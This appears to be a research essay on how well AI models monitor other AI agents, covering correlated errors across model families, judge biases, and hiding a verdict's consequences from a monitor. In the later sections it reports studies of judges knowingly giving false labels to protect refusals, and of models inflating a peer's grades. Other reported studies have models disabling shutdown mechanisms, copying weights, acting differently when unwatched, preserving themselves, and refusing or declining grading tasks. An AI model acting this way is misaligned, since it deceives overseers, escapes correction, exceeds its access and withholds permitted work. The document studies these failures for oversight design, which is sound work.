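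The programmers were students and the programs were short, so professionals working on large systems might do better or worse. The programmer with the most experience of such systems still made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson concluded that extra versions may add less reliability than they would if their failures were independent, not that they are useless.

Testing also cannot prove independence when failures have to be extremely rare, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. AI developers have the same problem with catastrophic actions, because there are too few real examples to measure how often two monitors miss the same one.

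### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar the mistakes of more than 350 language models were. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the study looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer.

One set of data came from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, where 71 models had answered exam questions with four options. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a leaderboard from the AI company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

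Models with a common origin agreed more often. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed more often than two average models, by about 13.5 points on HELM and 5 points on the Hugging Face data. Accuracy therefore mattered more than a shared developer on HELM and less on Hugging Face, but on both leaderboards, more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

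Choosing a monitor from a different company doesn't guarantee that it is a different model from the agent. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A developer looking for an independent monitor should compare its mistakes with the agent's before relying on it.

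These figures come from exams, and the measure doesn't carry over to monitoring. A monitor that can only flag or pass an action has only one way to be wrong about it, so two monitors that are both wrong always agree. A developer needs to know how often both monitors are wrong about the same action.

### Judges that resemble the models they judge

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that also works for yes-or-no verdicts. They call it CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, and define it as

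similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose one model answers 90% of four-option questions correctly and another answers 80%. By chance, both would be right on 72% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 0.7%, so they would agree on 72.7%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is the 7.3 points above chance divided by the 27.3 points possible, or about 0.27. A score of 0 means the models are no more alike than chance predicts, and identical, fully confident models score 1. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that favor the same option count as less similar if one is much less confident in it.

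Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard exam questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

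Judges also gave higher marks to similar models from outside their own family, so a monitor from another developer could still be too generous to an agent that resembles it. The higher marks may come from shared errors rather than favouritism. Goel and colleagues did not show that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

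Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The key overrated models less accurate than the one that supplied it, especially those from the same company, because it counted their shared errors as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it counted their correct answers as wrong wherever the key itself was wrong. A weak monitor checking a stronger agent could likewise raise false alarms about work beyond its abilities.

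Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the models' mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose, even when the models came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. If the trend has continued, today's best models are less independent of each other than the models in the study were.

### What a panel of models is worth

A developer might try to make up for shared mistakes by adding more monitors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of judges is

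9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.13 ≈ 2.2.

If monitors' errors were as closely related, nine monitors would give a developer about as much information as two independent ones, and a hundred would give only as much as 2.5.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time. The panel's majority vote was hardly better than the best single judge on this set (72.0% against 71.8%) and clearly worse on a second set (77.7% against 84.2%). People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable minority views. Whether an agent's action was right can be just as debatable, for instance when a user's request is vague.

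The effective number also depends on what a researcher measures. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li (2026) found that 32 judges were worth about 2 independent ones when measured by whether each answer was right or wrong, but 4 to 6.5 when measured by the variety in their errors. A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations that checked labels for online shopping were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel did better than every individual judge.

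The highest correlation comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already settled. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people. But forecasting adds a source of shared error, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. A monitor judging whether a user authorised a command doesn't have to predict the future, so the correlation between monitors is probably lower than 0.77.

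### How much a different family changes

Three studies from 2026 measured correlations within and between families. *SynthAVE* measured them for its shopping labels. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine providers on maths and general knowledge, then on a harder exam. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) had 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) judge whether fixed claims were true.

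None of these tasks is monitoring, so the last two columns show what the correlations would mean for two monitors that each miss 10% of violations.

| Task | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Both miss, same family | Both miss, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping labels | 0.53 | 0.34 | 5.8% | 4.1% |
| Maths and general knowledge | 0.53 | 0.46 | 5.8% | 5.1% |
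| Harder exam | 0.40 | 0.38 | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| True or false claims | 0.36 | 0.26 | 4.2% | 3.3% |

A monitor from a different family helps in every row, but by less than two percentage points. If errors were fully independent, joint misses would fall to 1%.

Even these figures may be too optimistic for larger groups of models. When Chen expanded the test to 67 models, all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (about 5%), roughly two and a half times as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models.

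Gorbett and colleagues explain why a lower correlation changes so little. They studied false agreement, in which two models accept the same false claim. As in the formula for joint misses, the rate of false agreement has two parts, one from each model's error rate and one from the correlation between their errors. The table shows both parts, as shares of all false claims, for the three families with more than one model.

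| Source of false agreement | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's own error rate | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Correlation between errors | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Total | 9.8% | 8.9% |

Choosing a monitor from a different family reduced only the part of the total due to correlation, by about one percentage point. Gorbett and colleagues obtained these results by using probes to read each model's judgement from its activations. With a second kind of probe, the total was 8.4% in both columns. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular pair is much more informative than knowing which companies made the models.

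Such measurements normally require the correct answers, which a developer often lacks once a system is in use. Gorbett and colleagues therefore ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must have made a shared mistake. A developer could similarly ask two monitors whether a user authorised a command and, separately, whether the command went beyond what the user had authorised. This method gives only a minimum estimate of shared mistakes, because it misses those that both monitors make without contradicting themselves.

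### Monitors looking for sabotaged code

The most direct evidence comes from *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026), which tested 24 open-weight models from nine families on 1,375 short programs, 172 of which contained a deliberate hidden fault. Each model's score measures how well it ranked the faulty programs above the honest ones when allowed to wrongly flag at most 10% of the honest ones. The models scored between 0.03 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0.05 is random guessing.

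Jha then averaged the suspicion ratings of pairs of monitors, using faulty programs from six other AI models. When the monitors had similar ability, pairing one with a monitor from a different family gave a result 0.008 lower than pairing it with one from the same family, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). Jha could rule out a benefit of more than about one extra faulty program caught in 128, but not a smaller one.

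The monitors' ability had a much clearer effect. Good monitors agreed because they found the same faults, while weak ones disagreed largely because they made different mistakes. A developer who picks monitors for disagreement may therefore end up with bad ones. Panels of three that Jha chose purely for disagreement scored 0.07 on new programs, compared with 0.73 for the best single monitor.

In an earlier version of the analysis, with 22 monitors, those from the same family agreed significantly more than those from different families. Adding two more monitors made the difference statistically insignificant. Other comparisons based on a few models per family could be just as sensitive to which models are included.

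Jha's results may understate the value of a second monitor in a system that stops the agent whenever either monitor raises an alarm. Averaging lets a weak monitor's low rating cancel a strong monitor's alarm. An either-monitor rule keeps every alarm but produces more false ones. The monitors were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and rated single programs instead of long sessions.

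A more basic limitation is that Jha compared the monitors' families with each other, not with the family of the system under review, so the experiment can't show whether a Claude monitor is worse than one from another family at catching a Claude agent. Jha cites a 2026 paper by Pinto that did vary the monitored system's family. Its title states that trained sabotage monitors "don't transfer across lineages". If that's right, a developer who switches to an agent from another family would have to retest the monitor and perhaps retrain it.

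### When a weaker outsider is worth using

Developers rarely have a choice between two equally good monitors. The best model from another company may be less capable than the developer's own, or may know less about the developer's tools and internal systems. The correlations from Gorbett and colleagues give a rough idea of how much ability a developer can reasonably give up for a more independent monitor.

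If one monitor misses 10% of violations and a second from the same family also misses 10%, the pair misses 4.2% when their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Replacing the second monitor with an equally accurate one from a different family lowers this to 3.3%, at a correlation of 0.26. But if the replacement misses 15% of violations, the pair misses 4.3%, slightly more than the same-family pair. If it misses 30%, the pair misses 6.6%. A replacement with fully independent errors could miss up to 42% and still be as useful as the monitor from the same family, but no study covered here found fully independent errors.

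The same arithmetic applies to an agent and a single monitor. If both misjudge 10% of doubtful commands, a monitor from the agent's model family would repeat 42% of the agent's mistakes, and one from a different family would repeat 33%. A monitor from a different family that misjudges 15% of doubtful commands would repeat 43%.

Collusion could reverse this conclusion. If the monitor is a copy of the agent and shares its hidden aim, it might approve every violation that serves that aim. A monitor from a different model family that catches only half of those violations would then be far better. A developer should therefore put ability first when the concern is unintentional errors, but has good reason to accept a weaker monitor when the concern is collusion.

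### Refusals and confidential logs

An outside model may refuse to review some logs. Logs can contain malicious code, threats or descriptions of crimes, which developers train their models to handle cautiously. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) found that models declined 6.4% of translations and 7.2% of summaries in legitimate legal work. Monitoring might produce more refusals or fewer, but they would probably be concentrated in the most alarming logs. A developer can treat each refusal as a flag and send the case to a person, though this could create a lot of extra work for reviewers if the monitored agent does legitimate security research. A company can retrain its own model to accept such logs, but it usually can't retrain a competitor's.

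Logs may also contain customers' data, unreleased code and other secrets. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes an outside investigation in 2026 for which OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts. A company that agrees to this after a serious incident may still refuse to send a competitor every session as it happens. Removing the secrets first can also remove evidence, since a monitor can't tell whether an agent copied a password if the password is missing from the log. A developer can avoid sending logs to a competitor by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but this limits its choice of monitors.

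### Alternatives to a different family

Giving the same model different instructions or further training may be enough. Jha describes an experiment by Koran and colleagues (2026), who used these methods to build twelve monitors from GPT-4.1 mini. About 95% of their varied five-monitor panels did better than a single monitor using the larger GPT-4.1, at roughly the same cost. But when Jha tried six sets of instructions on one small model, scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.23, and the best panel of these variants scored no higher than the best variant alone. A developer should therefore look for better instructions before paying for a panel or another company's model.

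Another option is to use a different kind of judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with two decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer but write no text. All the models graded essays, dialogues and other texts against lists of criteria. On 84 of the most confident mistakes by Jev, a decision model from TypeSafe, three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if the errors had been independent. For the second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 87% and 48%.

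This is weaker evidence of a shared blind spot than it looks. Human raters had disagreed about most of Jev's confident mistakes, so the "correct" grades in those cases were debatable. The Decider is also a retrained version of a Qwen language model, so it is less different from the other judges than its form suggests. Still, changing the output format clearly did not produce new errors.

Detectors called probes can also read a model's activations instead of its words. Gorbett and colleagues found that using probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims. Almost all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, and their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that classifiers and probes that screen users' requests mostly flagged requests the model would have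 refused anyway, and that combining two of them did not help. Reviewing an agent's actions is a different job from screening requests, but a detector that does it could have the same weakness if it catches only what the agent would have avoided anyway.

Finally, a developer can give the second monitor different information. In the experiments that compared families, every model judged the same material, so a case with missing or misleading evidence was hard for all of them. Suppose an agent deletes a folder it describes as temporary. Two monitors from different companies may both accept that description, while a monitor that can check the backups would detect that the folder held the only copy of a customer's files. The extra information must come from a source the agent cannot edit, such as the storage system's records.

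## Experiments on telling the monitor what its verdict will cause

More information about a case can help a monitor, but it doesn't need to know the consequences of its verdict to decide whether an agent broke a rule, and knowing them might do harm. In the economic theory of collusion, a supervisor who sympathises with a worker has more reason to stay silent when the punishment is harsher. American courts usually don't tell jurors what sentence a guilty verdict could carry, so that the verdict depends only on the facts. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether AI judges change their verdicts when they know the stakes.

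### The same answers with different stakes

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judges label a fixed set of 1,520 AI answers as safe or unsafe. The questions came from HarmBench and WildGuard, two collections of harmful requests, and from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions. The set had equal numbers of four kinds of answer: safe and helpful answers, subtly harmful answers, refusals, and openly harmful answers. A subtly harmful answer might explain how household chemicals react with each other but leave out the safety warnings.

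The judges were Qwen2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that writes out its reasoning. The third is a Qwen model retrained to imitate the original DeepSeek-R1, so it is related to both of the other judges.

Each judge evaluated every answer under four conditions. In the baseline, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task) described the judge only as a helpful assistant. The other three prompts added a short notice about the models under evaluation. One said that models with low scores would be retrained, another that they would be permanently shut down, and the third that models with high scores would reach millions of users. The experiment produced 18,240 verdicts.

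The main measure is the verdict shift, in percentage points:

verdict shift = share judged unsafe with the notice − share judged unsafe in the baseline.

A negative shift means the judge became more lenient. The answers were identical in every condition, so differences in their content cannot explain a shift.

Gupta and colleagues emphasise DeepSeek-R1's result on the subtly harmful HarmBench answers. The model judged 33.1% of them unsafe in the baseline and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to deployment, a drop of 9.8 percentage points. In a set of 150 answers, that is a drop from roughly 50 judged unsafe to 35.

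Typical effects were much smaller. The paper gives average shifts of −2.2 to −3.5 points for each judge and condition across HarmBench and WildGuard, but its detailed results imply averages of −0.3 to −2.6. The table shows those detailed results averaged over the three judges and four kinds of answer.

| Consequence in the notice | Shift on HarmBench | Shift on WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining after low scores | −3.2 | −1.1 |
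| Shutdown after low scores | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| Deployment after high scores | −2.8 | +0.4 |

Most of the leniency was on HarmBench. The shutdown notice had less effect than the retraining notice, although Gupta and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Some of the shift was an improvement, since Qwen2.5 wrongly called 10.0% of safe HarmBench answers unsafe in the baseline and only 7.3% with any of the three notices.

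The results on MT-Bench were mixed. DeepSeek-V3 judged 73.8% of the flawed answers unsafe in the baseline and 61.3% in the deployment condition, a larger shift than the one the paper emphasises. But all three judges became stricter about refusals in every condition. With the threat of shutdown, DeepSeek-V3 judged 66.3% of refusals unsafe, up from 55.0%.

### Other explanations for the leniency

A judge trying to protect the model's survival has no reason to be lenient in the deployment condition, because a low score would only leave the model's situation unchanged. Gupta and colleagues had expected judges to be stricter in this condition, since an unsafe model would reach millions of people. They suggest that judges were lenient because any mention of high stakes makes them avoid conflict. But a judge trying to help the model succeed would also be lenient, so the result doesn't rule out favouritism.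 A better test would add a condition in which a favourable verdict harms the model.

The statistical evidence for leniency is weaker than it looks. Gupta and colleagues count 58 of 72 comparisons with a shift of zero or below, and calculate that chance would produce this less than one time in a thousand. But that count includes comparisons with no shift, which are not evidence of leniency. Their detailed results contain 46 lenient shifts, 10 zeros and 16 shifts towards strictness.

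The 72 comparisons are also not independent, because each baseline is used in three of them. If a judge was unusually strict in one baseline run, all three conditions would look lenient beside it. Averaging the three comparisons that share a baseline leaves 24, of which 17 show a shift toward leniency, 5 show a shift toward strictness and 2 show no change. Chance would produce a split at least that lenient a little under 1% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because all the judges read the same answers. The average shift toward leniency is probably real but small.

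The cause is harder to identify because no condition added a neutral notice of the same length. The three notices also opened with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and described the task as safety monitoring, a critical audit or a deployment decision, while the baseline prompt did neither. The judges may have reacted to the emphasis or the task description instead of the consequence.

Gupta and colleagues also didn't repeat the baseline to see how much verdicts vary on their own. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, measured this for nine models on difficult cases. Repeating the question, adding a random string to the system prompt or reordering two arguments changed 2% to 9% of verdicts on average, depending on the model. Changes in opposite directions partly cancel out, so if 5% of 150 verdicts changed at random, the net shift would typically be about 2 percentage points in either direction. That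 is as large as many of the shifts Gupta and colleagues found, but much smaller than 9.8 points.

Additional text can also make verdicts stricter. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) added irrelevant details, such as version numbers, to a safety policy. Across four judges and 800 verdicts, 35 changed from safe to unsafe and 8 changed the other way. The net shift of about 3 percentage points towards strictness is similar in size to the effect of stating the stakes on HarmBench, but in the opposite direction.

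In two other studies, the added text was relevant to the task and judges became more lenient. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) compared verdicts on a rule given alone with verdicts on the same rule given in a set of 57. For each of six judges, including the other rules significantly changed verdicts on 65% to 79% of the rules, almost always towards finding fewer violations. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) varied the worked examples given to one small judge. When three of the four examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 86% of answers, while human reviewers accepted 56.5% of the same answers. When three of the four were rejections, the judge's acceptance rate did not show a matching drop.

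Extra text therefore doesn't always cause leniency, so length alone is less likely to explain the results of Gupta and colleagues. But content unrelated to consequences can produce shifts as large as the ones they found.

Sensitivity to such framing also varies between judges. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models with instructions to be lenient or strict when marking answers. The lenient instruction reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by about 10%, while Qwen3 14B's accuracy barely changed under any of six such instructions. Developers should therefore test the specific monitor they intend to use.

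### The search for the stakes in the reasoning

Gupta and colleagues report finding no mention of the stakes in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for any of 4,560 verdicts. They conclude that reading the reasoning does not reveal the bias.

The search covered only keywords, so it could have missed paraphrases. It is also strange that it found no matches, because the list included ordinary words such as "production", "consequence" and "permanently", which should turn up by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful answers. A fault in the search would explain this better than a true absence of these words. The detailed results cover only about 3,460 of this judge's verdicts, so some of the data may be missing. Having a person read a few hundred of the traces would be a much better test.

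### Labels that would remove a behaviour

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a report on Anthropic's alignment blog, included the reversed condition missing from Gupta and colleagues' study. They gave judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction from its operator, the person or business directing it. In ten, the operator wanted help with experiments meant to distress AI models. The other eight concerned systems for surveilling citizens. The judge had to say whether the model had followed its operator's instructions. Because the model had refused, the correct label was "non-compliant", even if the refusal was admirable.

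In the standard condition, the judge was told that the developer would use non-compliant transcripts to discourage similar behaviour in future models, so an accurate label would help train the refusals away. In the reversed condition, the developer would discourage whatever the judge labelled compliant. In a third condition, the judge was told that it worked in a training pipeline but not what its labels would cause. In a fourth, it was told neither. The table shows how often five Claude models gave the wrong label, out of 90 verdicts in each condition.

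| Judge | Accurate label would train refusals away | No consequence stated | No mention of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 25.6% | 8.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 22.2% | 18.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 38.9% | 51.1% |

Leaving out one sentence about the verdict's consequence reduced wrong labels by 40 to 58 percentage points, which is the best evidence so far for hiding consequences from a monitor.

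Reversing the consequence had an even larger effect on Opus 4.8, which then gave the wrong label in only 3.3% of verdicts. Mythos Preview's rate fell to 16.7%. The standard and reversed notices were almost identical and both mentioned training, so the judges were responding to what their labels would do, not to the length of the notice or to high stakes in general.

The judges often cited the consequence openly in their reasoning, at least in the summaries that Lynch and colleagues could see. One summary of Sonnet 4.6's reasoning called the task "a sophisticated attack on the training pipeline itself". Reading a judge's reasoning can therefore sometimes expose the problem, although Gupta and colleagues reported that the judges in their study did not mention the consequence.

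In many of these cases, the judge acknowledged the refusal and then knowingly gave a false label that protected it. This is closer to collusion than to unintentional leniency, even though nobody offered the judge anything. In the economic model, the judge's motive corresponds to V, the value a supervisor places on the outcome itself. The judges were mostly defending a kind of behaviour they approved of, whereas in peer-preservation a model protects another model from shutdown. In some of its reasoning, though, Opus 4.8 treated the label as a threat to its own future versions.

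Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels in the standard condition, from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. Every refusal came from a Claude model. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because they were deliberately searching for failures and chose transcripts about things that Claude models tend to defend. Transcripts about something that Gemini or GPT models tend to defend might reverse the ranking. The rates show that this failure can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary monitoring.

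### Clearer rules and permission to abstain

Lynch and colleagues also tried to fix the problem without hiding the consequence. They added a stricter definition that counted any refusal or delay as non-compliant, even for ethical reasons. Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, and the other Claude models' rates fell to between 6.7% and 23.3%.

The judges did not all become accurate, though. Mythos Preview gave no valid label in 75.6% of cases, mostly because it declined to choose one. Opus 4.8 was the exception, with 92.2% of its labels correct. Refusals are inconvenient, but developers can spot the problem more easily than with false labels, which look like ordinary results.

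The researchers then returned to the original definition and added a third option, "decline to label". The Claude judges used it most of the time, but still gave wrong labels in 4.4% to 26.7% of cases, and none gave the correct label. Allowing judges to abstain therefore reduces false labels without producing correct ones, so a person would have to review many of the cases.

The same bias appeared in models that investigated a case themselves before labelling it. In ten runs each, Opus 4.6 mislabelled every case, Sonnet 4.6 mislabelled 70%, and GPT-5.4 mislabelled none. None of the 30 runs with the consequence reversed had an error. In one mislabelled case, Opus 4.6 accurately described the refusal in its report but then labelled the model compliant.

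### Separating the verdict from the decision

A developer can use this by asking a monitor for findings instead of a decision. The monitor might report that an agent deleted a folder, quote the command, and estimate the probability that the user had not authorised it. A separate program or a person then decides whether to warn, retrain or shut down the agent. The monitor's instructions shouldn't describe that second step, and the monitor shouldn't have access to dataset names, job titles or internal documents, which can also reveal it. In Lynch and colleagues' simulated workplace, Opus 4.7 learned from the documentation that its labels would train models not to refuse, and submitted false labels.

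Some consequences can't be hidden from the monitor. In Claude Code, for example, its verdict immediately decides whether a command runs. The developer can still conceal what happens later, such as whether blocked commands become training examples. Blocking a command also does the agent little harm, since it can usually try a safer route, so a sympathetic monitor should have little reason to lie.

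The monitor also shouldn't know the threshold for action. Suppose the developer investigates every session that scores above 70 out of 100 for suspicion. A monitor that knows this can give a score of 69 to a session it wants to protect, and the score will look almost right. If it doesn't know the threshold, it has to lower the score much further to be confident of staying below it, and a back-check is more likely to detect the change. The developer shouldn't train the monitor on the final decisions, because it could learn the threshold from them.

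The monitor still needs to know the rules it is applying, and its verdicts depend heavily on the rules' wording. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient version covering the same risks, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe. A monitor should respond to a real change in the rules, but this sensitivity makes editing the policy a poor way to adjust how often the system raises an alarm. A developer can keep the policy fixed and move the numerical threshold instead.

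Mixing real cases with tests, such as planted violations, leaves the monitor unsure what each verdict will cause. A false verdict on a test protects nobody and may expose the monitor. This works only if the monitor can't recognise the tests. In a separate experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked that the situation might be an evaluation in 12 of 20 runs, while models from other developers did so in at most 2 of 20. A model might also recognise a test without saying so.

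Before relying on these results, a developer can test how much its own monitor is affected by being told the consequences of its verdicts. It can have the monitor judge the same logs under four conditions: no notice, a neutral notice, a notice that flagging the agent will harm it, and a notice that clearing the agent will harm it. Repeating the no-notice condition shows how many verdicts change by chance. If verdicts differ little between the two harm notices, hiding the consequences is probably not worth much effort.

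### Whether a monitor can guess the consequences

A capable model can probably infer without being told that a report of sabotage could have serious consequences. Its training data may include public descriptions of how AI companies respond to misbehaviour, and it can recognise a monitoring task from the format of the log.

Lynch and colleagues' results are moderately encouraging here. If judges had been guessing the consequence from the mention of a training pipeline, removing that mention should have reduced their errors, but it made a clear difference only for Opus 4.7. The researchers also found no judge that cited the likely use of its label without having been told that use. Many of the remaining errors came from judges reinterpreting the question, for instance by treating a refusal as obedience to some higher rule.

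But the experiment made it unusually hard to guess what a verdict would cause. A judge told only that its labels will help train a model can't tell whether the developer will reward or discourage a refusal. In real monitoring, it is obvious that developers won't reward sabotage, so a monitor trying to protect the agent can work out which verdict would help, even if it can't tell whether the penalty is a warning or a shutdown. Hiding the consequences removes a prompt to think about them and makes the monitor less certain how severe they are, but it is unlikely to stop a capable monitor that already intends to lie.

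### What the monitor still needs to know

Hiding consequences can also make a monitor less useful, because the right level of caution depends on what a flag will do. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed violation and p the probability that the action is a violation. If a correct verdict costs nothing, flagging is the cheaper choice when

p > F / (F + M).

If a flag pauses the agent briefly, F might be 1 and M might be 99, so the monitor should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being a violation. If a flag halts a whole project, F might be 33, and with M still at 99 the threshold rises to 25%. A monitor that must answer yes or no but isn't told F will raise too many alarms in one case or too few in the other.

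The solution is for the monitor to report p and its estimate of the harm separately, leaving the decision-maker to supply F. This means hiding from the monitor what will happen to the agent, but not what the agent's action could do to other people. The monitor needs information about whether a deleted folder held temporary files or a hospital's patient records, since that affects both M and how urgently someone should review the case.

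A monitor that doesn't know how its labels will be used can't object to that use. Lynch and colleagues consider it acceptable for a judge to refuse to label, and some of their judges had an understandable reason to refuse, because the labels would have trained future models to assist with surveillance. Hiding that purpose might produce more accurate labels, but it would also prevent the judge from warning that the developer's plan was bad. The developer could have a different model or a person review how it uses the labels, so that the reviewer can raise objections without affecting individual verdicts.

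## Experiments on monitors that protect the system they judge

The Claude judges that gave false labels were mostly defending a kind of behaviour, but a monitor might also lie to save a particular system. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would do this for another model that faced shutdown. They found some form of this behaviour, which they call peer-preservation, in all eight models they tested. The models came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and three Chinese companies.

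### Grading a model that faces shutdown

The experiments take place at a fictional company. In the grading tasks, one model evaluates another, and the company will shut the other model down if its grade is low. In one task, the evaluator marks 20 of the other model's outputs against a benchmark. In another, it summarises a year of financial data for the other model and gives a grade from A to C. The researchers chose the data so that an honest evaluator would give a failing grade. Nobody asks the evaluator to prevent the shutdown.

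The evaluator also received a record of how well the two models had worked together. It listed a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good relationship, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one. Depending on the version, the record was in a company file, in a company file and also mentioned in the evaluator's instructions, or in a memory summary that the evaluator retrieved. The researchers invented the history, so the evaluator had only a description of past dealings.

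An evaluator can also give too high a grade by mistake, so the measure of inflated grades subtracts a baseline. If a model passed a failing peer in 15% of runs but made the same mistake in 5% of baseline runs, its inflation rate would be 10 percentage points.

The study's most striking figures measure shutdown tampering and weight copying, not false grading. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97%. A monitor that can only read logs and write reports cannot change shutdown settings or copy weights, so it could help the system it judges mainly by giving a false verdict.

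At least some of the inflated grades were deliberate. The researchers gave the models a scratchpad and told them that nobody would monitor it. In it, Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scoring against protecting its peer. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical justifications for marking wrong answers as right, and reasoned that this would lift the peer above the shutdown threshold. In some cases, a model pretended to grade accurately when it thought people were watching, then raised the scores or rescued the weights when it thought they weren't, which grading mistakes alone would not explain.

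Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team does not know why the models do this. The models may be playing a role, repeating patterns from their training data, applying a rule against harm too broadly, or acting on a real preference for keeping models running. False grades are a problem whatever the cause, but a model that is playing the role of a loyal machine might not give them when it reads thousands of routine logs.

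The scenario may also have encouraged the behaviour. Google DeepMind had reported a few weeks earlier that models almost never schemed to save themselves once researchers removed language stressing the importance of the assigned goal. Song said her team's prompts contained no such language. But the prompts did give the evaluator a partner, a trust score and a shutdown threshold, and a real monitor doesn't need to see any of these.

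Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes refused the task openly, calling it unethical and arguing that its peer deserved an appeal. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports a similar range of responses in a separate experiment with four models, which either overrode the shutdown decision, refused on moral grounds or complied fully.

Yang also asked the models to evaluate themselves. Adding information about a peer raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. A developer who asks a model to report on its own conduct should therefore avoid mentioning other systems the model works with.

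### The replication and the human colleague

In September 2026, an independent replication tested five of the eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and relationship. In most tasks, the effect went in the same direction as in the original study. Evaluators favoured their peers regardless of the relationship, but more strongly when it was good.

Across the behaviours tested, the new rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash in their own unchanged setup, their results also differed from their published ones, possibly because Google had updated the model. On the tasks that involved copying weights, more reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so.

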